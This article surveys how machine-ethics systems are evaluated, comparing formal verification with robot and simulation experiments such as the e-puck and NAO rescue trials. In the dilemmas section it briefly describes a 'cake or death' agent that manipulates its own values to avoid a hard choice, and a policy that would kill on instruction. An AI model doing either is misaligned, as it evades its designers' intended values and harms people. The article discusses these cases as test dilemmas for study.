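# Formal verification and experiments in the evaluation of machine ethics

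## Ethical decision systems, what they are judged on, and the two kinds of check

Researchers in computational machine ethics write programs and build robots that choose between courses of action partly on ethical grounds, or that advise a person who has to choose. A care robot may have to weigh a patient's safety against the patient's wishes, and an uncrewed aircraft may have to pick a place for an emergency landing. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) describe its target as what James Moor called an explicit ethical agent. Such an agent represents an ethical principle and works out from it what to do in the case at hand, roughly as a chess program represents the board and works out the legal moves. A cash machine is not an explicit ethical agent, because it pays out the right sum only because its programmers wrote it that way, and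 nothing inside it represents honesty.

Such an agent does not choose its own standards of right and wrong. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) therefore hold the people who develop or deploy it responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical, and those people need a way to check.

### How the systems reach a decision

In a top-down approach, the designers write the ethics into the system as explicit rules, duties or scores for consequences. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes an assistive robot for rehabilitation patients that follows nine written rules. The robot uses its camera to watch a patient exercise and count the repetitions. Under one rule, if the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it instead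 announces that the session is suspended. Other top-down systems use numbers. Zhong and colleagues describe a home robot that scores each available action from −5 to 5 under each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics (do no harm to humans, obey them, preserve yourself) and performs the action with the highest total.

A bottom-up approach learns to decide from examples, human judgments or rewards. The best-known case is Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021. Its developers trained it on a large collection of people's moral judgments about everyday situations, and it answers questions about new ones. They gave it no list of rules, and any regularities it follows are in the weights of a neural network. Such a system is still not neutral between moral theories. As Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) argue in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, somebody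 has to configure a learning system to consider some features of a situation and ignore others, and one that considers an act's consequences but never its motive already has part of a moral theory built in.

A hybrid approach combines encoded principles with learning. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson discuss a care robot whose patient asks for a fourth glass of wine. Pouring it would respect the patient's autonomy but go against the duty to prevent harm. The Andersons would settle the conflict with a principle that the machine has learned from earlier cases. Charisi and colleagues explain that each training case in this method compares two actions and marks one as more ethical. Each action has an integer for every relevant feature, such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, showing how far the feature is present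 or absent. The program the​n extracts a general rule for preferring one action to another.

The boundaries between the approaches are not sharp. Charisi and colleagues list this method among the learning approaches, while Zhong and colleagues classify a medical adviser by the same researchers as a hybrid and concede that such sorting is partly a matter of interpretation. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) recommends a hybrid when neither rules nor learning alone meets all the requirements, and says the difficulty is combining the two. For anyone checking the result, the label probably matters less than what the learning produces, which is a readable rule in the Andersons' case and a large set of network weights in Delphi's.

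### Three criteria, and a missed dose of medicine

Researchers judge these systems on three criteria. The normative criterion is whether the system obeys a stated ethical principle or rule. The descriptive criterion is whether it judges as people do, either the general public or experts. The third criterion is computational efficiency, which is measured by the resources the system needs to reach a decision, chiefly time. Efficiency matters most where a late decision is useless.

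A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) simulates a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident snoozes the reminder, then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine has not been taken. It can report this to a care worker, which protects the resident's health but overrides their apparent choice. It can merely record the incident, which respects that choice but does not protect their health, or it can remind the resident again. One of the robot's written rules requires it to report the incident if the resident acknowledged the reminder but did not take the medicine.

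Ramanayake and Nallur created six cases by varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. They also asked a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience what the robot ought to do.

| Medicine | Doses already missed | Written rule | Practitioner's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact (a painkiller) | 0 | Report | Only record |
| Medium impact (blood pressure) | 0 | Report | Report, but later, at step 19 |
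| High impact (insulin) | 0 | Report | Report at step 10 |
| Low impact | 2 | Report | Only record |
| Medium impact | 2 | Report | Report at step 10 |
| High impact | 2 | Report | Report at step 10 |

A robot that always follows the reporting rule passes the normative criterion in all six cases but agrees with the practitioner in only four. When the medicine is a painkiller, the practitioner would not involve the care worker.

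The opposite result is just as easy to produce. Ramanayake and Nallur's own design is a hybrid that can override a written rule if stored expert opinion favours doing so and the override fits the robot's "character", a set of adjustable weights for autonomy, wellbeing and risk. With the weights set towards autonomy and a high tolerance of risk, the robot only recorded the incident in both painkiller cases, which broke its rule but agreed with the practitioner. Two ethicists rated its conduct in those cases at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5.

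The descriptive standard here is one person's opinion, and a different practitioner, or the residents, might well judge differently. A claim that a system judges "as people do" is incomplete without specifying which people. Efficiency is a separate matter, since either robot could be quick or slow. Zhong and colleagues note that speed, unlike ethical performance, is generally comparable across systems, but that it gives no information about which system is ethically better.

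### Proof over a model, and a sample of runs

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. It starts from a specification, the exact statement of that property, usually in logic. For the medicine robot, let *missed* stand for "the resident acknowledged the reminder and the robot then saw no dose taken". One possible specification of the reporting rule is

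φ = □(*missed* → ◇*reported*)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". In words: whenever a dose is missed, a report follows sooner or later.

Even this small formula settles points that the English rule leaves open. A robot that keeps reminding the resident for an hour before reporting would satisfy it. A stricter formula that requires the report at the very next step would rule that robot out. φ also requires a report even if the resident takes the pill at the next reminder. The practitioner's answers suggest that no single deadline is right, since the preferred time for a report varied with the medicine and the missed doses. Someone has to settle these points before anything can be proved.

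The verifier also needs a mathematical description of the system. Dennis and Fisher describe two forms of proof. If the description is a model M, consisting of the system's possible states and the steps between them, the verifier tries to show M ⊨ φ, which means "φ holds of M". If the description is itself a logical formula ψ_S, the verifier tries to deduce φ from it, written ⊢ ψ_S ⇒ φ. Model checking, the more common method in machine ethics, establishes M ⊨ φ by automatically searching every possible execution of a finite model or program.

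Much of this work concerns BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions by explicit rules over their beliefs (what they take to be true), desires (their goals) and intentions (what they have committed to doing). A BDI version of the medicine robot might believe that a dose of insulin is missing and want the resident to stay well, and have a rule that turns the two into an intention to report. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot in which such an agent acts as a governor over the rest of the software. A planner suggests tasks and a simulator predicts how each would turn out. The governor takes these predictions as beliefs and uses its rules to rank the tasks by Asimov's laws. Beliefs, rules and intentions are symbols in the program, so a verifier can write specifications directly about them.

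An experiment runs the system on a robot, in simulation or on a set of test questions, and records what it does. In Ramanayake and Nallur's experiment, four differently tuned robots each went through six cases, making 24 combinations, with at most 29 time steps in each run. These runs are a sample of the robots' possible behaviour. The simulated resident always snoozed and acknowledged reminders until the robot reset its timer, so the results contain no evidence about a resident who gives in at the second reminder. A single run in which the robot breaks a rule refutes the claim that it always obeys that rule, but a hundred runs without a violation support the claim without establishing it, and how strongly they support it depends on how the researchers picked the situations.

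Coverage is the share of possible situations and system components that a check examines. Charisi and colleagues write that testing is less exhaustive than formal proof and yet "can cover many more scenarios". Both claims can be true if the proof is exhaustive only over M, and M leaves out part of the robot. Suppose M contains only the decision rules. A proof of M ⊨ φ then covers every sequence of inputs that the rules could receive, but not the sensor that detects whether the resident took the pill. If the resident drops a pill and the sensor registers it as taken, *missed* never becomes true and no report goes out, yet the theorem remains correct. A trial with a physical robot could reveal this fault, but only if it appears in one of the few situations that the researchers had time to stage.

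### Verification and validation

Verification, formal or not, compares a system with its specification. Validation checks whether the system, or the specification it meets, does what people want in its real setting. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work in which the two checks gave different results. They had based a smart-home controller on the principle of double effect, a doctrine with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad results. Among other conditions, the principle forbids using a bad result as the means to a good one and requires the good to outweigh the bad overall.

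Dennis and Fisher tested the controller on a house fire after dark. It could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The occupants' safety counted +10, and having the lights on counted −1 because it consumed resources. They expected the controller to do both, but it ruled that option out. People could see to leave only if the lights were on, so having them on, a slightly negative outcome, had become a means to the rescue.

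The program had applied the principle as written. The fault came from combining the principle with a plausible description of the house. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue that a top-down system is not necessarily safe once its stakeholders have read and approved the encoded values, since many people would have read this description and noticed nothing wrong. The researchers behind the system could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further effect of the lights being on, which removes it from the causal chain leading to the evacuation.

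Both verification and validation can use either proof or experiment. An engineer who runs a robot through test cases to see whether it keeps its written rules is verifying it informally. Dennis and Fisher also used formal tools for validation, to find out whether they had chosen the right rules. They wrote down the plain requirement that the home evacuate in any fire, day or night, and tried to prove that it always would. Much validation still depends on the outside world, including regulators who set standards and users who have to live with the machine.

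A researcher with a criterion for assessing a particular type of ethical decision system can use proof, experiment or a combination of them. The researcher needs to know which of these can show whether that type of system meets the criterion, how many of the possible situations and how much of the machine the result covers, and how much specialist labour, computing time, laboratory time and consultation the work requires.

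## What surveys of the field found about the choice of technique

Several surveys record which techniques researchers have used on which kinds of system. Zhong and colleagues make the most direct claim about the choice of technique, which is that it depends on both the criterion and how the system makes decisions. Their evidence, a classification of published papers, supports some parts of this claim better than others.

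### How the papers divide

Zhong and colleagues sort papers first by where the system's ethical guidance comes from. This may be a general principle such as Kant's categorical imperative, the rules of one profession such as military rules of engagement, scores for consequences, a set of virtues, or a collection of judgments from experts or the public. They also record whether the system is top-down, bottom-up or hybrid, which criterion the researchers applied, and whether the evaluation was empirical (an experiment) or formal.

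A table merged from the survey lists has one row per paper. About 70% of the work that draws on rules or consequences is top-down, and about 80% of the work that draws on datasets or examples is bottom-up. The few virtue-based systems are split equally between the two approaches. Nearly half of the top-down papers contain no evaluation, whereas most bottom-up papers contain one. Researchers who evaluate their systems usually apply a normative criterion to top-down systems and a descriptive one to bottom-up systems. Few papers of any kind assess computational efficiency.

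These shares apply only to the papers Zhong and colleagues surveyed, which they chose to be representative of the field but not exhaustive. The survey focused on single agents and covered systems of several interacting agents only briefly.

Approach and criterion go together so closely that the shares cannot separate their effects. Unusual pairings are more informative. Shim and Arkin (2017) wrote explicit rules for a robot that mediates between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers and intervenes if, for example, the patient starts yelling. Someone could in principle prove that the robot keeps its rules, but the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* lists its evaluation as a test with non-experts. Such a proof would not have shown what non-experts think of the robot's conduct, so here the criterion seems to have mattered more than the approach.

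### The table of examples

Zhong and colleagues also print a table of ten example evaluations, with seven under empirical methods and four under formal methods. Only one study appears under both, by Bremner and colleagues (2019), who model-checked a robot controller and also ran experiments with it. Zhong and colleagues state that they left out many other studies to keep the table readable, so it can't be used to estimate how common each technique is in the field or how often studies combine them.

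The table is also weak evidence about the criterion, because it lists criteria and techniques in separate rows and only four studies appear under both. Three of these evaluate efficiency, two by experiment and one by proof. The fourth, listed under the normative criterion, uses model checking on a consequence engine, a component that simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes and keeps the ethically best actions. No study listed under the descriptive criterion has an entry for technique.

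All four formal studies in this small set concern top-down systems, with explicit rules or scores. The experiments cover both decision approaches. The empirical row includes robots that follow Asimov's laws, but also Delphi and a program by Abel and colleagues (2016) that learns from rewards. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses only related work on ethical machines that come with an evaluation, and its examples show a similar contrast. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker on their consequence engine, whereas the Andersons proposed comparing their machine's choices with an ethicist's.

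There is at least one exception, a system built by Noothigattu and colleagues (2018). It learns models of individual people's preferences from their answers to driving dilemmas, then combines these into one collective preference. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* classifies it as bottom-up, and it is the only system the paper marks as having both a test and a proof. So a system that learns can still have a proof if some part of it has an exact mathematical description. Here that part is probably the method of combining preferences.

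### Are normative checks mostly formal or mostly empirical?

Zhong and colleagues give two answers about the choice of technique. When discussing problems with current evaluations, they observe that systems with a normative source and a normative criterion tend to undergo formal checks more often. In the next part of the survey, which reports patterns from their merged table, they write that normative evaluations of top-down systems are typically empirical. Most top-down systems have normative sources, so the two statements are about largely the same papers.

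The two statements could both be true if the first compares normative work with descriptive work. For example, if 8 of 20 normative evaluations were proofs and 12 were experiments, and none of 20 descriptive evaluations were proofs, then proof would be more common in normative work even though most normative evaluations were experiments. But this is a generous reading of the first statement, and Zhong and colleagues give no figure for either. The second is better supported because it comes from a paper-by-paper table, while the first is a general impression.

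*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, covers 49 papers describing 48 systems, found by searching eight databases and following up related work. It divides evaluations into tests, proofs, informal evaluations and none. A test compares the system's output with a standard, which may be non-expert opinion, expert opinion or a set of laws. The survey's table allows a rough comparison for top-down systems, listing eight with tests and at least seven with proofs.

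However, only three of those eight tests used laws as the standard, and two of the three involved robots that follow Asimov's laws. The other five compared the system with people's judgments. If a normative check means a check against stated rules, proofs outnumber tests by at least seven to three, which supports the first of the two statements. The numbers are almost equal if every check of a top-down system is counted. There are so few papers that reclassifying a handful would change either result.

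A normative criterion seems to permit both proof and experiment. Researchers have used each to check whether systems obey their rules, and neither survey shows that one clearly dominates. There is firmer evidence that most proofs concern top-down systems and that researchers who want to know whether a system agrees with people collect people's judgments. Neither pattern explains why a particular team chose its technique. Zhong and colleagues note that researchers cluster around the methods of their own disciplines, so a logician may both build and check a system with logic because those are the tools logicians know.

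### Why so many top-down proposals go unevaluated

The two surveys agree most closely on how many papers lack an evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that over half of the papers they surveyed have no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a walk through an example scenario. Their table shows the same for about half of the top-down systems, which is close to the "nearly 50%" reported by Zhong and colleagues, who also do not count a walk-through as an evaluation. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers, so the share would be higher if they had counted everything published on the subject.

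Zhong and colleagues suggest incomplete implementation as the main reason. An experiment needs a program that accepts a situation and returns a decision, and many logic-based papers stop at translating an ethical principle into logical notation. Their survey describes a design by Bringsjord and Taylor (2012) for a war-fighting robot that would act on divine commands written in a formal logic. A computer can check a supplied proof in this logic but cannot find one, which the robot would need to do to determine whether it may destroy a particular building. Until it can, it produces no decisions to compare with a rule or with anyone's opinion. Even a working logic-based system depends on people to encode all the relevant facts by hand, which makes each additional test case laborious.

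In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this action is risky" can be true to a degree. According to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), several projects use fuzzy logic to model ethical risk but omit the final step, which turns degrees of truth into a definite output. An experimenter can inspect such a system's risk estimates but cannot observe what it would do. The paper concludes that fully implemented and validated fuzzy systems for ethical decisions "remain unexplored". It puts forward a competing proposal, but its conclusion matches what Zhong and colleagues found for logic-based work in general.

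Learning systems avoid much of this difficulty. Training produces a program that gives answers, and developers can test it on examples they held back, with little extra work. Even so, not all of the earlier systems were evaluated. Tolmeijer and colleagues list no evaluation for a neural network by Howard and Muntean (2017) that learns patterns in human moral decisions. Only about 10% of the papers they surveyed relied purely on learning. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics* that systematic reviews of work before 2020 tended to leave out agents that learn from rewards. The good record of bottom-up papers in the 2025 survey is therefore probably due in large part to recent work with large datasets.

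Incomplete implementation explains the lack of experiments better than the lack of proofs, because a paper that states its principles in logic already contains much of the model needed for verification. Some proofs may have been done but not reported as evaluations. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that logicians often treat model checking and theorem proving as part of the implementation, and that some don't even mention using a model checker. Tolmeijer and colleagues still ask for a separate evaluation, because a logically consistent system may not act as expected in real cases.

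### Dilemmas as tests, and the lack of common standards

Researchers who do run their systems often choose the test situations themselves. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, found that simulated dilemmas were the most popular method of evaluation and that four recurred:

- In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers on one track or one worker on another, and someone has to choose the track.
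- In the burning room, a robot has to decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it.
- "Cake or death" concerns an agent that is still learning its values. Asked to choose between baking a cake and killing someone, it may manipulate its own values to escape the hard choice.
- In the lying dilemma, a healthcare robot finds that lies and guilt would get a patient to exercise.

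Researchers usually count an implementation as successful if it resolves a dilemma in a particular way. For a system with stated principles, this is a small normative check, because it shows that the principles produced the expected answer in one case. It does not show that the answer is right, since people disagree about these dilemmas, and it is little evidence of how the system would behave in ordinary situations. Nallur accepts that the dilemmas are mostly extreme and may reflect the biases of the technologists who use them, but he expects researchers to keep using them because engineers need benchmarks and nobody has offered an alternative.

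Tolmeijer and colleagues are more optimistic about finding one. They argue that runaway trolleys are very rare and that in many fields experts and the public largely agree on adequate moral behaviour. They propose collecting typical cases from each field, with answers that its experts accept. This could work for a reminder robot in a care home, but it would leave out the cases on which experts disagree, which may be the ones where people most want to know what the machine will do.

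The surveys differ on which systems have been evaluated. Nallur compares ten implementations on seven features, which include evaluation by user study and by simulation but not by proof. Three of the ten have a user study, five have a simulation, and four have neither. One of those four is an agent for an uncrewed aircraft that Dennis and colleagues (2016) had verified by model checking, as Nallur explains elsewhere in the article. The table below compares this agent's classification with those of three other systems: the reward learner by Abel and colleagues, a humanoid robot by Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) that follows Asimov's laws, and HERA, by Lindner and colleagues (2017), which expresses several ethical principles as logical formulas.

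| System | *Implementations in Machine Ethics* | Nallur | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | Informal, example scenarios | Simulation | Empirical |
| Aircraft agent | Proof by model checker | Neither | Formal |
| Humanoid robot | Test against laws | Simulation | Empirical |
| HERA | None | User study and simulation | Not among the examples |

Such disagreements arise easily. HERA, for example, uses a model checker to decide whether a principle permits an action, so the model checker is part of the system and running it does not evaluate the system.

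Shared tests have begun to appear, mainly for systems that learn. Zhong and colleagues describe benchmarks that pair short written situations with human judgments, and a simulated electricity grid in which reward-learning agents have to share energy fairly. They find much less support for systems that do not learn from data. This is likely because a language model can read a written anecdote directly, whereas someone has to translate it into symbols for a rule-based robot, and two teams might translate it differently.

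*SEED-SET* (2026) describes a more general testing framework for autonomous systems. It models measurable outcomes separately from stakeholders' preferences and uses both to decide which scenarios to test next. Language models can stand in for the stakeholders, which reduces the burden on people but makes the results depend on how accurately the models imitate them. Users must supply the ethical criteria, and the framework's developers take no position on which criteria are correct. Two teams could therefore use the same software with different criteria and get results that can't be compared.

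## Experiments with robots and simulated agents

To test a normative criterion by experiment, researchers put the system in a situation where a principle requires particular conduct and compare what the system does with what the principle requires. The test is informative only if a system without the principle would act differently. The researchers also have to decide what counts as obeying the principle, which is difficult when a machine makes many small decisions in a row.

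### A robot that blocks the way to a hole

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, ran one of the first such experiments on physical machines. They first imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot's consequence engine simulates four possible moves and scores the danger of each predicted outcome, with 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

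| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous to the person. Here that means moving ahead and to the right, even though this leads to a collision. Winfield and colleagues compare this rule to Asimov's first law, which also forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

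The physical version used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One e-puck, the rescuer, had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The stand-in could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. It did have infrared sensors and turned away from obstacles, so the rescuer could save it by getting in its way.

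Every half second, a laptop simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations for the rescuer. Because there were so many options, the researchers replaced the hand-assigned scores with a formula. The formula favoured progress towards the rescuer's own goal, but when the simulation predicted danger for the stand-in, it gave more weight to moving towards the stand-in.

In the first set of trials, the rescuer was alone and its direct route led through the hole, which it avoided every time. In the second set, the stand-in was also present, and each time the rescuer left its route, intercepted the stand-in and then resumed its journey. The rescuer's starting point and goal were the same in both sets, so the detour was a response to the stand-in. The paper does not give the number of runs for either set.

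The third set added a second stand-in, at the same distance from the hole as the first. The rescuer saved at least one of them in about 58% of runs. It saved only one in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, according to a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014).

With only 33 runs, the margin of error is wide. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is 41% to 73% for the true rate of saving at least one, and 3% to 24% for the rate of saving both. The data therefore do not show that the rescuer saves somebody in more than half of runs.

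In the 14 failed runs, the rescuer had time to save one stand-in but saved neither. Winfield saw in the videos that it started towards one, detected the danger to the other almost at once, and turned, which left too little time to reach either. He calls this dithering. The consequence engine started afresh every half second with no memory of its previous choice, so nothing made the rescuer finish a rescue it had begun.

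It is unclear whether the rescuer broke its rule in those runs, because the rule's wording leaves open whether it applies to each move or to the overall result. At each half second, the rescuer may well have picked a move that scored as well as any other for the two stand-ins, in which case it obeyed the rule at every step. Over the whole run, however, it let two "people" come to harm when it could have saved one. An experimenter has to choose one reading before counting failures. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the stand-ins but deliberately left it out, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

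### Asimov's laws on humanoid robots

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017; dated 2018 in the surveys) extended the method to all three of Asimov's laws in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. They used two small humanoid NAO robots in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with one table at location A and another at location B. One robot stood in for the human and could give spoken orders. The other had an "ethical layer", a consequence engine that could override its current goal. In each experiment the researchers designated one table as dangerous.

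| Dangerous table | What the "human" does | What the laws require | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Stands still, gives no order | Protect itself | Abandoned its goal of B and went to A |
| B | Stands still, orders the robot to B | Obey, despite the danger | Went to B |
| A | Walks to A, gives no order | Protect the human, despite the danger | Blocked the human, then went to B |
| A | Walks to A, orders the robot to B | Protect the human before obeying | Blocked the human, then went to B |

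These experiments are a well-designed test of a normative criterion, because each one checks one part of the order of priority among the laws. The researchers used the same code throughout and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and the dangerous table. A robot that only avoided danger would have passed the first experiment and failed the second.

The ethical layer ran about once a second. It used the direction of the human's gaze to infer which table the human was heading for, and evaluated at most five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points along the human's predicted path. For each destination, it converted the predicted distances from the danger into safety scores between 0 and 1. If the human's score was above 0.75, the ranking depended on the robot's safety and on whether the robot was obeying an order. At 0.75 or below, the ranking depended only on the human's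 score.

The layer enforced the best option only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2, which stopped small amounts of noise from switching the robot back and forth. None of the four experiments included a second human, so they did not test whether this margin prevents dithering between two rescues. If two people were in equal danger, neither rescue might beat the other by 0.2, and the layer would then enforce neither.

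*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the e-puck version evaluated every action on a grid, whereas the NAO version evaluated a sample of the options. If the only successful rescue requires a destination outside the sample, the NAO cannot choose it, and trials in which the sample includes a good enough option will not reveal the problem.

The conditions also favoured the robot, whose top speed was about 8 centimetres per second compared with about 3 for the human, which made it easier for the robot to intercept. The plots for the first three experiments show five runs each, and Vanderelst and Winfield report no failures.

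### Faults that appear when the machine runs

The third e-puck trial surprised its designers. The arrangement was almost symmetrical, and a noiseless simulation with identical starting positions would presumably have ended the same way every time. In the arena, the robots started at slightly different places and times. Because the rescuer made a new decision only twice a second, these differences determined which stand-in it detected in danger first, and often whether it saved anyone.

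A physical run includes noise and delay even if nobody anticipated them, whereas a proof covers them only if somebody writes them into the model. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares when they re-implemented the e-puck's consequence engine for model checking. The rescuer's rule ranks actions but sets no time limit for committing to one, and only a trial revealed that this mattered.

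Trials can also show that a known simplification is harmless. The e-puck's engine modelled a stand-in as continuing in a straight line at its current speed. Real e-pucks do not drive perfectly straight, but Winfield and colleagues found that the frequent restarts corrected the error as the rescuer came closer.

However, a trial can reveal sensing faults only if the robot does its own sensing. In both studies an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers gave the e-puck the location of the hole. The e-puck would therefore have performed just as well if it could not recognise a hole with its own camera. The NAO did have to recognise spoken orders, so a recognition error could have spoiled a run.

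Both studies also used robots as stand-ins for people. The e-puck rescue worked because the stand-in automatically turned away from obstacles, and the NAO rescue because it stopped within half a metre of the other robot. A person might step around the robot and carry on towards the hole.

### Two dilemmas worked out on paper

*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) reports experiments on two of the field's recurring dilemmas, "cake or death" and the burning room. The experiments are calculations of expected reward rather than repeated runs of an agent, which probably explains why the surveys disagree about how to classify them.

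Abel and colleagues treat ethical learning as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that maximises its expected total reward when it cannot observe all the relevant facts. Here, what the agent cannot observe is which values are correct. In "cake or death", it considers two possibilities equally likely. Either baking a cake for one person is ethical and earns 1, or killing three people is ethical and earns 3. The wrong action earns 0, and the agent may ask a companion first at no cost. The three relevant policies have these expected rewards:

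- Bake at once: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what the answer implies: ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

The agent therefore asks. The dilemma is meant to expose agents that make their task easier by avoiding the answer, but this agent cannot do so because the correct values are a fixed fact about its surroundings. However, the policy that passes this test would kill three people if the companion said that killing was ethical. The calculation tests whether the agent seeks and follows guidance, not whether it recognises that killing people is worse than baking them a cake.

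In the burning room, a robot can fetch an object by a short route or a long one. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7, and the long route is slow enough that the object burns with probability 0.05. The reward for delivery is 10 by the short route and 6 by the long route. The penalty for losing the robot is 20 if the owner values it more than the object and 5 if not, and the penalty for asking the owner is 0.5. When there is a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7 whichever the owner prefers, and the short route at −11 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.5 if the owner prefers the object. They conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire.

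Their figures do not fully support this. If both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth at most ½ × (5.7 + 6.5) − 0.5 = 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long route without asking. Asking is better only if the robot already assigns a probability above about 63% to the owner preferring the object.

The values for the short route are also calculated inconsistently. The 6.5 includes the full 10 points for delivery even when the robot burns, but the −11 includes them only when it survives. Calculating the 6.5 in the same way as the −11 gives −0.5, which makes the long route best whatever the owner prefers.

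A reader can find such errors because every assumption is written down, which is an advantage over a robot trial. But the calculation covers very little. Each state of the burning room consists of five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the room is on fire, and the owner always answers truthfully and at once.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes *n* runs without a failure. If each run independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

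(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Five runs of a NAO experiment without a failure are therefore compatible with a robot that fails almost half the time. That would be a poor basis for trusting a rescue robot, although Vanderelst and Winfield present their work as a proof of concept, not a safety case. No bound on the failure rate can be calculated for the first two e-puck trials, because the number of runs is unknown.

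The bound also applies only to situations like those sampled. The e-puck never failed with one stand-in, but with two it saved neither in 42% of runs. Three thousand runs without a failure would have put the failure rate with one stand-in below about 0.1%, but would not have revealed the failures with two.

### What the runs cost

Nallur writes that checking the NAO robot's ethics "requires expensive and careful experimentation". The equipment included an arena, four overhead cameras and two humanoid robots with reflective markers on their heads. The work also needs people who can program the robots, set up each situation and study the recordings. Winfield and colleagues expect that validating ethical robots will take ethicists as well as roboticists.

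Typical e-puck runs lasted 15 to 21 seconds, so 33 runs amount to little more than ten minutes of movement. At 20 seconds each, 3,000 runs would take about 17 hours. If staff needed two minutes to reposition the robots for each run, that would add another 100 hours. All of this time would go to a single arrangement of the robots and the hole. Each new arrangement would take as long again, which is why physical trials tend to cover few situations.

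Researchers cannot responsibly send people towards real holes to test whether a robot will stop them. Using stand-ins for people avoids this risk but leaves human behaviour out of the test. Simulation also avoids the risk, needs no robot hardware or resetting between trials, and can run unattended on many computers. Simulating the e-pucks would not have made each one run much faster on the same laptop, because the consequence engine already used the whole half second between decisions for its own simulations. A simulated trial also contains only the noise and physical effects that its programmers included.

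### Shared dilemmas and generated tests

Inventing good situations for experiments takes work, and sharing them would reduce it. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) proposed an open collection of dilemmas in *Cake, death, and trolleys* and built a prototype that researchers can search and add to. They think philosophers' dilemmas such as the trolley problem are less useful as benchmarks, because developers normally choose a moral theory before deployment and do not expect the machine to compare theories.

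They prefer two other kinds. One is common-sense dilemmas, such as "cake or death", whose answer is obvious to people but not to a machine. Baking the cake is correct, so an agent that asked and then killed on instruction would fail, although Abel and colleagues calculate that this behavior is optimal.

Machine-ethics dilemmas arise only for artificial agents. For instance, a lorry could take control from any driver who heads for a crowd, which would prevent some terrorist attacks. But hijackers could then stand in front of the lorry to make it stop, and overpower the driver.

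Bjørgen and colleagues also show how to encode a dilemma for a machine. In the tunnel dilemma, a self-driving car must either hit a child or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, Sarah. They describe each action with eight yes-or-no features. Driving on harms a person other than the owner, and swerving harms the owner and property. Both violate Sarah's autonomy, since the car decides for her. The encoding is easy to share, but it omits the probability that the child or Sarah would survive, which a real car would have to estimate.

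The prototype's record format has fields for a dilemma's features, actions and duties but none for the accepted answer, so experimenters must still supply their own standard of success. The collection also relies on a small research community to contribute and a moderator to remove duplicates. It is incomplete, according to the description of the deposited data, *DilemmaZ* (Bjorgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2017). Even a complete collection would consist mainly of single choices, like the question-and-answer benchmarks for language models. A single choice between two rescues would not expose dithering, which arises from a sequence of choices made under time pressure.

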